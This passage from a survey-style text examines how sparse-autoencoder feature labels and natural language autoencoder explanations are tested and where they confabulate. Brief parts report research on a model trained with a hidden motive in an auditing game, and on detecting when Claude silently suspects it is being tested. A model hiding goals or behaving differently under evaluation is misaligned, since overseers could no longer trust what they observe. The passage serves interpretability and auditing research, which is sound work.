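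To test the predictions, they took up to 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers, eight from Gemma 2 9B and eight from Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on the text that activated each feature most strongly, switched the feature off, and measured the change in the score of the model's top token. The intervention subtracts only what the feature writes, so it preserves the reconstruction error. For comparison, they switched off a non-semantic feature that was active at the same point in the text and whose writing direction had nearly the same length.

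The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change in the token's logit was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. A drop of 0.8 more than halves the token's odds relative to any token whose logit stays the same.

This is good evidence that the predicted effects persist through the later layers. The comparison is fairly easy, however, because both effects are on "freezer", the token predicted for the semantic feature, and nothing had suggested that the other feature would affect it. Liu and Deng also tested each feature only where it was most active, so the results don't show how well the prediction holds for weaker activations.

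They used the same approach for features that direct attention. By combining a feature's output with the next layer's attention weights, they predicted whether the feature would change which earlier tokens the current token attends to, or how much later tokens attend to the current token. Switching off features that affect the current token's attention changed that attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as switching off a matched feature. For features that attract attention from later tokens, the ratio was 9 to 37. A label such as "legal documents" could correctly describe the texts that activate one of these features and still omit its most important effect.

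### Do better labels make better controls?

If features with good labels do what their labels suggest, SAEs with higher label scores should also be better for steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what the model writes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs, using five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B).

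For each SAE, they calculated the average label score and then amplified 100 labelled features while the model followed instructions. A language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

The SAEs' ranking by label score agreed only weakly with their ranking by steering score. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.298, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. If two of the SAEs are picked at random, the one with the better label score also has the better steering score about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, but slightly negative among those with 520 or more.

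Steering worked poorly overall, with average scores of 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues raised the scores to between 0.29 and 0.40 by choosing the features that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were. Label scores had almost no correlation with the size of this improvement (−0.07).

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the best steering features. The second correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it uses each SAE's percentage improvement over its starting score. An SAE that steers badly at first has more room to improve, so the correlation could be near zero even if SAEs with better labels gave the best final results.

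Poor steering doesn't refute a label that only describes when a feature fires. A feature can reliably detect errors in code without making the model write faulty code when someone amplifies it. Good steering isn't strong evidence that training found the right directions, since Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with partly frozen directions edited facts about as well as fully trained ones. Wang and colleagues compared averages for whole SAEs, so their study can't show whether the features with the most accurate labels within a single SAE also steer best.

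## What happens when the explanation itself is trained by reconstruction

Training an SAE can't make its labels true, because the labels don't exist until training is over. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), by contrast, trains the explanation itself. One language model describes an activation in words, a second model reconstructs the activation from those words alone, and training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. If rewarding reconstruction makes explanations true, we should see that effect in NLAs.

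### From an activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to several of Anthropic's Claude models. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with the activation inserted where the stored vector for one token would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and outputs a vector of the same size as the activation.

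For an activation **h**, a description $z$ and a reconstructor $R$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-R(z)\|_2^2$$

averaged over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbaliser writes for them. The team first scales every activation to a length of 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves its output closer to **h**. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because its only influence on the error is through the words it happens to choose. Each description earns a reward of $-\|\mathbf{h}-R(z)\|_2^2$, and training makes high-scoring descriptions more likely.

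This loss does not require the descriptions to be in English or to be true. The two models could converge on a private language, or the verbaliser could copy the text that produced the activation. In some early experiments, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even though explained variance rose.

To prevent this, the team gives both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text and lists the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this list from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. During reinforcement learning, a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from the wording it learned. Explained variance is 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of reinforcement learning.

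Both measures introduce motives into the explanation. The prompt tells Claude to focus on what the model must be "thinking about", so the verbaliser starts by imitating one model's expectations about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The penalty then favours readable prose.

### Evidence that the text is informative

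The team tested the descriptions on five tasks where it knew some of what the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models it studied, though sometimes only slightly. On classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these scores show only that the descriptions preserve information.

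The case studies are stronger evidence because the team checked each one by another method. They returned to the couplet in which Claude rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's text for Opus 4.6 already mentioned a rabbit. The team edited that text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's real activation. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

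In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's text kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began. The team therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language. In a third case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The NLA's text indicated that the model had worked out the answer before it saw the tool's result, and a separate analysis using SAE features supported this.

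Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, also describes an auditing game. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind the odd habits of the specially trained model that recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. Auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data that created the motive. Auditors without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that linked them. The team had revised the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, which helps tools that read those internals, but they used the same final rules for every auditor.

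In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about a document's author, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. Under almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the document itself. The descriptions must therefore draw out something that Qwen doesn't report when asked directly. Some of the inference may happen in the verbaliser, though, since it is a full language model with its own training.

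### How much of the text is false

The same descriptions contain many false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. About 64% of its claims about a text's themes were right, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details such as quotations. The team recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

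Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim hurt it more than deleting a false one. Even so, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. These claims were all about the text, so anyone can check them. The claims that matter most in an audit are about what the model is planning or suspects, and nobody has a comparable error rate for those.

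### Starting from Carthage, and from false descriptions

In 2026, another team tested how much an NLA depends on Claude's summaries. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the summaries used in the warm start. This is close to the basic test for motivated explanation, because the activations stay the same while the verbaliser's prior changes.

In the first experiment, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, every description ended with it too. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all of them in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the way through the run. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes can't help the reconstructor distinguish activations, so the verbaliser got more reward by using the space for something else.

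The team then had Claude express a love of Carthage throughout each summary, which should be harder to remove. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end of training, 2 descriptions in 1,000 still mentioned it. Neither expressed affection for it, and one was about Carthage College. Reconstruction can therefore remove a bias if the biased words take up space without carrying information about the activation.

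The last experiment tested false statements that do carry information. Claude had to write statements that were related to each text but false. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and Claude wrote that the text traced the art to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, the team used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

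| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training made its claims very slightly more truthful, but made the normal NLA's claims much less truthful.

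The team suggests two explanations. A few true words may account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was writing falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last token, reached an explained variance of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages when it reads about textiles, a reconstructor can learn to associate mentions of fishing villages with text about textiles.

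These experiments used one small, fairly old model and only 20,000 documents. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims than any NLA in these experiments, even though its explained variance was lower, at 0.61. "Plausible" here means true of the text, which isn't the same as true of the model's computation. If a model misreads a passage, an accurate description of its activation will be false about the passage. But misreading can't explain the gap in the table, because both NLAs were describing the same model's activations.

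### Usefulness and confabulation rise together

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three open models and measured usefulness and truth separately. They measured usefulness by having a judge model answer questions about the original text after reading only the description. They measured truth by having a second judge compare each claim with the text. The assertion risk is the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support. A third judge counted writing defects, such as unfinished sentences and contradictions.

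The descriptions clearly became more useful. One test used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge who lent the book. Early in training, the judge typically gave the right answer 2 to 3 times as much probability when it saw the correct description as when it saw the description of the other text. A few hundred steps later, it gave the right answer 3 to 11 times as much.

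Confabulation rose as well. Lek and colleagues combined assertion risk and writing defects into one index, which correlated with explained variance during training at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that both climb during training will correlate, so these figures don't prove that better reconstruction causes more confabulation. The index also makes the change in truthfulness look larger than it was, because writing defects roughly doubled while assertion risk rose by at most 11 percentage points from an already high level.

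That high level is the more worrying result. In four NLAs Anthropic released for open models, 76 to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, although a judge could answer 79 to 86% of classification questions from the same descriptions. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three surnames are wrong, but two end like "Grizzell", so they may still have helped the reconstructor.

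Longer training doesn't always make the text more useful either. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several auditing tests over 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Results on all of them improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer. Information can be useful to an auditor but contribute little to rebuilding a vector.

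### A true statement that earns no reward

Lek and colleagues found one reason reconstruction can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four vectors: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The reconstructor must output a vector of length 1. If it guesses one of the four with no description, the squared error is 0 when the guess is correct, 4 when the activation is the opposite vector, and 2 when it is either of the other two, for an average of 2.

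Suppose the description is "horizontal", which is true and rules out half the possibilities. If the reconstructor guesses right, its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is still 2. If it guesses up, the error is 2 every time. No guess does better, because the average error depends only on the mean of the remaining vectors, and left and right average to zero, just as all four vectors did. "Horizontal" therefore doesn't reduce the average error, although a reader would learn something from it.

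Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a second source of information. Along with the description, it receives a noisy copy of the activation,

$$\mathbf{x}=a\,\mathbf{h}+b\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\qquad a^2+b^2=1$$

where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is random noise, and its task is to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is right, *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.6, and the noisy copy happens to be (0.5, 0.5). This copy is equally close to right and up. Without a description, the best estimate is about (0.40, 0.40), which has a squared error of 0.52. The word "horizontal" rules out up and down, so the best estimate becomes (0.80, 0) and the error falls to 0.04.

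The activation is visible anyway when there is almost no noise, and the task becomes the original one again when almost everything is noise. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels and rewards descriptions that keep the total low. This total is related to how probable the real activation is given the description, so a description is rewarded for ruling out wrong possibilities even when the average stays the same.

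| | Assertion risk, ordinary NLA | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | Writing defects, ordinary NLA | Writing defects, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Usefulness stayed about the same on average. The improvement is real, but most claims are still unsupported. The four-vector example explains only part of the improvement. It shows why Flow-NLA can reward true information that the ordinary loss ignores, but not why false information should stop being rewarded. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that the text supports an explanation or that the explanation faithfully describes the model's mechanism.

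Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding truth directly. A judge model scored each description's claims against the text and its likely continuations, and this score became part of the reward. Using this reward for only the last fifty steps of training made the claims considerably more accurate, with little loss in performance on most other tests. When the reward applied throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors by writing vague descriptions. For a passage about Korean language courses and Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained for truth throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting". In both versions, the judge ignored claims it couldn't check, including any about the model's inner state, so the reward for truth didn't cover the claims an auditor most needs.

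### False words that work as a code

The second explanation for the false-start result was that a reconstructor can learn to use false claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found this happening in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly. Small language models learned to write stories from a template with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and a thing found at the end. Dingeto trained an NLA on activations from partway through the stories, then changed one word of a description at a time and measured how much the reconstruction score dropped. The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. One description scored 0.94:

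| Slot | Word in the story | Word in the description | Drop when that word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Thing found | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. Painting appears only later in the story, so the activation can't contain it, and "paint" must be carrying information about something else. Dingeto calls such words private codes and found them in all five runs with standard training.

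To confirm that the code was specific to the pair, Dingeto passed the descriptions to a reconstructor that had trained separately. In the slots with codes, the share of words that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, though the new reconstructor could still use the true words. This is a better check than rewording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had paraphrased their NLAs' descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, and took the small drops in reconstruction as a sign that the text held little hidden information. But a code based on false meanings could survive translation, because the French word for "market" still means a market.

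Nobody has shown that large NLAs rely heavily on such codes. In the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto found that reconstruction depended on only about 2% of specific claims, whether true or false. The true figure is probably higher, because the same method often missed information that the activation was known to contain. Reconstruction in that NLA seems to depend mostly on the general topic, so most false details neither help nor harm it.

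Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study instead of the NLA. While the model trains, linear classifiers predict chosen facts, such as the place in the story, from its activations. Adding their error to the model's loss pushes the model to store those facts where a linear classifier can find them. In the artificial stories, new NLAs then described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to about 45%, but the reconstruction still depended on false words.

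The remedy covers only facts chosen in advance, and applying it to a finished model requires more training. The benefit fades within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers. Even when the remedy works, it confirms only what an activation stores, not how the model uses it. Editing the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behaviour.

### Identifying a state is not explaining it

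Even a description that is true of the text may be wrong about the model. Šekrst and Geld imagine an NLA description that identifies a state by its response to apologetic words such as "unfortunately", then adds that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part characterises what the state does. If someone deleted the second part, or replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the edit changed the reconstructed vector, regardless of whether either claim was true.

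A second example is based on the Dallas experiment. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. If the two phrases led to equally good reconstructions, they would get the same score, although only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. The feature swap in that experiment did test this account.

This argument changes how to read Anthropic's finding that deleting true claims damages reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that a test of truth would treat all false claims alike. The results fit a simpler account, in which the reconstructor responds to how close the words come to the right region of activation space, and true claims help most because they usually come closest.

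One might object that editing a characterising phrase can change behaviour. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a system prompt gave a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even one. When the team changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word refers to a state that affects the choice. But that state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

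A similar doubt applies to Anthropic's most prominent use of NLAs, detecting when Claude suspects a test without mentioning it. NLA text suggested this suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when the team made test prompts more realistic, but it would also have fallen if Claude's internal state only tracked how artificial a prompt looks. The rate rose when the team steered Claude with a direction taken from prompts stating that it was being tested. The prompts' appearance explains this rise less well, but the rise could still reflect the topic of testing more than a belief that a test is happening.

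The argument proves that a reconstruction score can't guarantee that a claim about what a state does is true, but it doesn't show that such claims are usually false. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are useful for prediction. They collected surprising behaviours from real conversations and found causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30.

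A second AI model then read each conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Access to an NLA didn't improve its predictions. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, it said that the feature caused the behaviour only 0.6% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument. The test may be hard for NLAs because the causes were already visible in the conversation. In the auditing game, the model's hidden motive stood out in the NLA's text because the conversation never mentioned it.

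Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the NLA contributed to Anthropic's case studies. Claude Opus could guess the hypothesis in each published case from a description of the behaviour alone. An NLA could still help an investigator decide which of several reasonable guesses to check first.

### What carries over to SAE labels

The problem of private codes doesn't carry over to SAEs. An SAE's decoder never takes a label as input, so the wording can't become a channel between two models that train together. Computing SAE features also involves much simpler operations than running a verbaliser, which can draw on everything a language model has learned and add inferences that the activation doesn't support. One label has to fit an SAE feature wherever it fires, so researchers can test the label on as many new texts as they like, whereas an NLA produces a new description for every activation.

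However, the same separation removes a safeguard. Reinforcement learning deleted the sentence about Carthage because it wasted space. If a labelling model added that sentence to every SAE label, nothing in the SAE's training would remove it, and a judge scoring the labels might ignore it. The loss also wouldn't correct a less obvious bias, such as a habit of describing features in terms of intentions, so only a later test of the labels could expose it.

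The gap between identifying and explaining is almost the same here, because a label can predict when a feature fires without explaining what the feature does. Karvonen and colleagues also ran their prediction test with SAEs. The predicting model could look up the labels of the 15 most active features at up to 32 points in the conversation, and could do so several times, but it predicted no better than when it had only the conversation to read.

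## Tests that guard against the interpreter's own expectations

Most of the tests so far check a label after someone has written it. Researchers can also act earlier, by limiting what the labeller knows or by removing some of the labeller's choices. Each precaution stops expectations from influencing a label in one way, but usually not in others.

### Hiding where a feature came from

Raters who don't know which method produced a feature can't score their preferred method more generously. Bricken and colleagues hid the source from raters in 2023 when they compared features with neurons, but this may have helped less than it seems, because raters can sometimes guess the source. For example, a rater who sees academic citations, Korean text and HTTP requests together can guess that they come from a neuron.

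Dunefsky and colleagues compared two kinds of feature that are harder to tell apart. They shuffled 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features, looked at the texts that most activated each one, and checked where each came from only after rating them all. They found clear patterns in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. That difference is well within chance for samples of this size, which fits their conclusion that the two kinds are about equally interpretable. But the count includes very simple patterns. Of the 38 SAE features, 16 seemed to fire on a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features.

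Language models now do some of the blind rating. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes an SAE design with fewer trained values. Two language models rated 25 features from each of three SAEs, with each feature identified only by an anonymous ID. The samples were matched for how often their features fired, so firing rates couldn't explain a difference in ratings. The raters found a label for all 25 features of the standard SAE, 24 from a version with 2.6 times fewer trained values, and 21 from a version with even fewer. The paper describes the first two results as statistically indistinguishable, but a sizeable difference could go undetected with only 25 features per SAE.

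*From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that interprets features and scores its own interpretations. To check the agent's scores, two researchers rated 40 of these interpretations without seeing the scores or each other's ratings. One agreed with the agent's pass or fail on 38 features and the other on 37. Blinding kept the researchers from simply following the scores, but they were judging whether an interpretation was plausible, and convenient labels are usually plausible.

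*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests features without labeling them. A feature counts as interpretable if a person or a language model can tell the texts that activate it from texts that don't. The wording of a label therefore can't make a feature seem more interpretable than it is, but the test also can't show whether a label such as "deception" is right.

### Guessing a feature's role before reading any text

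Dunefsky and colleagues also tried hiding the text itself. They worried that someone who has seen what activates a feature will look for a circuit that fits and ignore the parts that don't, which would make a faulty method look better than it is.

In each of eight or nine blind case studies (their paper gives both figures), researchers picked a random feature from the ninth layer of a GPT-2 small transcoder and tried to work out what activates it. They could use the weights and trace which earlier features contributed on a given prompt, but they could refer to prompts and tokens only by number.

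For feature 355, the researchers started with token 37 of prompt 5701, where the feature was strongly active. Two first-layer features contributed from the same position, and their weights matched semicolons. Features at earlier positions matched an opening bracket, surnames, and years such as 1973. The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons inside citations. A second prompt gave a similar pattern, with a feature whose best matches included "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". They read the texts, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", only after analyzing both prompts.

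A guess this specific is unlikely to be right by luck. However, the rules had a gap. Most first-layer features respond to a single token, so a list of the active ones reveals much of the hidden text. In six of the studies, the researchers therefore did not let themselves use that information.

This procedure stops a researcher from fitting the circuit to a label they already believe, but they still choose when to end the search, whether the guess matches the text, and which case to describe at length. A correct guess also shows only that the transcoder's weights predict when its feature fires. This could be true even if the transcoder computes its output differently from the model.

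### Drawing features at random

Random sampling prevents researchers from presenting their best features as typical. How much it establishes depends on the size of the sample. If all *n* labels in a random sample turn out to be right, the share of right labels in the whole dictionary could still, at 95% confidence, be as low as

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 74% for a sample of 10 and 94% for a sample of 50. It would be 98% for the 162 features and neurons that Bricken and colleagues rated if all of them had been features with correct labels.

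A sample also represents only the pool it comes from. Researchers often narrow the pool first, for instance to the most active features or to those that respond to a topic, and their expectations can influence that choice. Sampling at random from the whole dictionary can also mislead, because when a small share of the features accounts for most of the activity, the sample will mostly contain features that are seldom active. Whoever labels the sampled features still has the same expectations when labeling them.

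### Looking for texts that break the label

A labeller who has to test a label on new text may find that the label is wrong. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that runs such tests. It reads the ten excerpts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four labels. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the label is right, and runs the text through the model. Depending on the activation, it accepts the label, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries another text.

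Neuronpedia had labelled one feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", but neither activated the feature, and the new label mentions only the ending of "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, responds to locks in multithreaded code, which keep two parts of a program from using the same data at once. The agent tried "He turned the lock on the door", saw no response, and added to the label that everyday uses of "lock" don't count.

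Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's method on 10 random features from each of four layers in three models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same excerpts. One score measured how well someone could use a label to write new text that activates the feature. Averaged over the twelve layers, it was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 for the agent. The other score measured how well a label predicted activations on text the labeller hadn't seen. Here the gap was smaller, with 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method and 0.71 for the agent. The second comparison is fairer because the agent practises the first task while it writes its labels.

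The agent is better at catching labels that are too broad than labels that are too narrow. Suppose a feature fires on text about any sport, but its label is "chess". Every text about chess activates the feature, so the label passes. Only a text outside the label, such as one about tennis, would show that the label is too narrow, and the rule for accepting a label doesn't require testing such a text.

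The option to keep a label after a contradictory result makes sense when the test text was poor, but it needs care because people protect favourite ideas in the same way. GPT-5 also supplies every part of the loop except the activation, so the model that judges a label has the same habits as the model that wrote it.

A labeller that writes its own tests can avoid hard ones. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead choose negative examples that are similar to the positive ones, so a label has to distinguish between similar sentences. They also write each label as a set of components, which suits features with several triggers, and revise it in steps. They report that existing labels tend to be too broad and that their test exposes biases in earlier methods.

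### Limiting false discoveries

A researcher who searches a large dictionary for something will usually find it. If 512 features have no connection to sentiment and the researcher tests each at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 will appear to have one, and the researcher can then label them as sentiment features in good faith.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs to limit such errors. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through Pythia-70M, kept the 512 most active of an SAE's 32,768 features, and generated a fake copy, or knockoff, of each. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real features, but Enkhbayar made them without using the sentiment ratings, so they can't add any information about sentiment.

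A classifier then predicted sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. Each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least *t* is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones win by at least *t*. The method picks the smallest *t* for which

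$$\frac{1+\text{number of features with } W_j\le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j\ge t}\le 0.1$$

and selects every feature that wins by that margin. Here *t* was 0.158, and 129 features passed, which means that at most 11 lost by as much. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than a tenth of the selected features should be false discoveries on average.

The method assumes that the knockoffs follow the same joint distribution as the real features. This is doubtful because Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, while SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero. The 10% target is therefore not guaranteed.

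Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A feature for French place names should fail a test of sentiment, and a feature that carries the same information as another may fail because the classifier uses only the other one. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading, but irrelevant features often score below zero by chance, and the method relies on this.

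The knockoff procedure makes it harder to report lucky correlations, but it doesn't use the features' labels. Seven of the ten highest-scoring features were active on more than half of the inputs, so a short description such as "praise" may not fit them well. A researcher could still give any of them that label, and the procedure would produce the same result.

Choosing when to stop a test can also produce false discoveries. A researcher who checks the result after every few prompts and stops once it looks significant will eventually find an effect that isn't there. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera switches features off in paired runs and keeps a running total of the evidence that each one matters. If a feature doesn't matter, its total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The researcher can therefore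 stop at any time without raising the error rate, and a further correction accounts for testing the whole dictionary. The test measures whether the model needs a feature, so a useful feature can still fail if the model has a backup route.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that corrections of this kind handle only the easiest of four problems, error from chance and from variation between runs. The other three are that the kind of explanation may fit the model badly, that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, and that the researcher may have measured something other than what the label claims. For instance, a researcher might show that a concept is detectable in the activations and then report that the model computes it. Comparing a feature's results with those from a randomised model helps with this last problem.

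The paper also describes preregistration, one of the reforms psychologists adopted after many published findings failed to replicate. Researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they see the data. If a labeller registered a label along with the results that would refute it, they couldn't quietly reinterpret the label afterwards.

### Do some features encode reasoning?

A dispute over features for reasoning shows several of these weaknesses. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of thought before they answer, often with words such as "perhaps", "wait" and "alternatively". In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) supposed that these words mark moments when the model is reasoning internally. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and looked for features active around such words.

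They began with words that R1 uses much more often than the reference solutions to the same problems do. From these, they removed words that are common in books and chose ten, guided by research on how people talk while reasoning and by their own reading of the model's output. They then scored each feature:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i=\frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7}-\frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

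Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average activation from two tokens before one of the ten words to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average everywhere else. Dividing by the sums turns these averages into shares of all feature activity. $H_i$ is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and falls towards 0 if it responds to only one.

Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46, which they describe as features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Their expectations could have influenced this selection in two ways. Only features active near words they already associated with reasoning could score highly, and the people who checked the features knew what they were looking for. The researchers could have made the check blind by mixing the 200 with randomly chosen features.

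Two further experiments are better evidence. In the first, the team amplified features while the model solved problems. One feature raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 16 to 20 out of 30. Others made the reasoning up to about 20% longer. But the team had tested all 46 features on another benchmark, MATH-500, and picked nine that did best, so some of the reported improvement on MATH-500 is probably luck. The team also compared these results with those of the unamplified model, which doesn't show what amplifying an unrelated feature would do. The feature with the largest gain on AIME made the reasoning slightly shorter, which doesn't fit the idea that these features help by prolonging it.

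In the second experiment, Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the original Llama model with ordinary text, then continued training it with reasoning text, with the reasoning model, or with both. At the start, none of the 46 features had a close match in this SAE. After the further training, 4% had one with reasoning text alone, none with the reasoning model alone, and 51 to 60% with both. The original model processed the same reasoning text, so the features seem to depend on something the reasoning model learned. That could be a process of reasoning, or a new way of representing words like "wait", which the reasoning model has learned to write.

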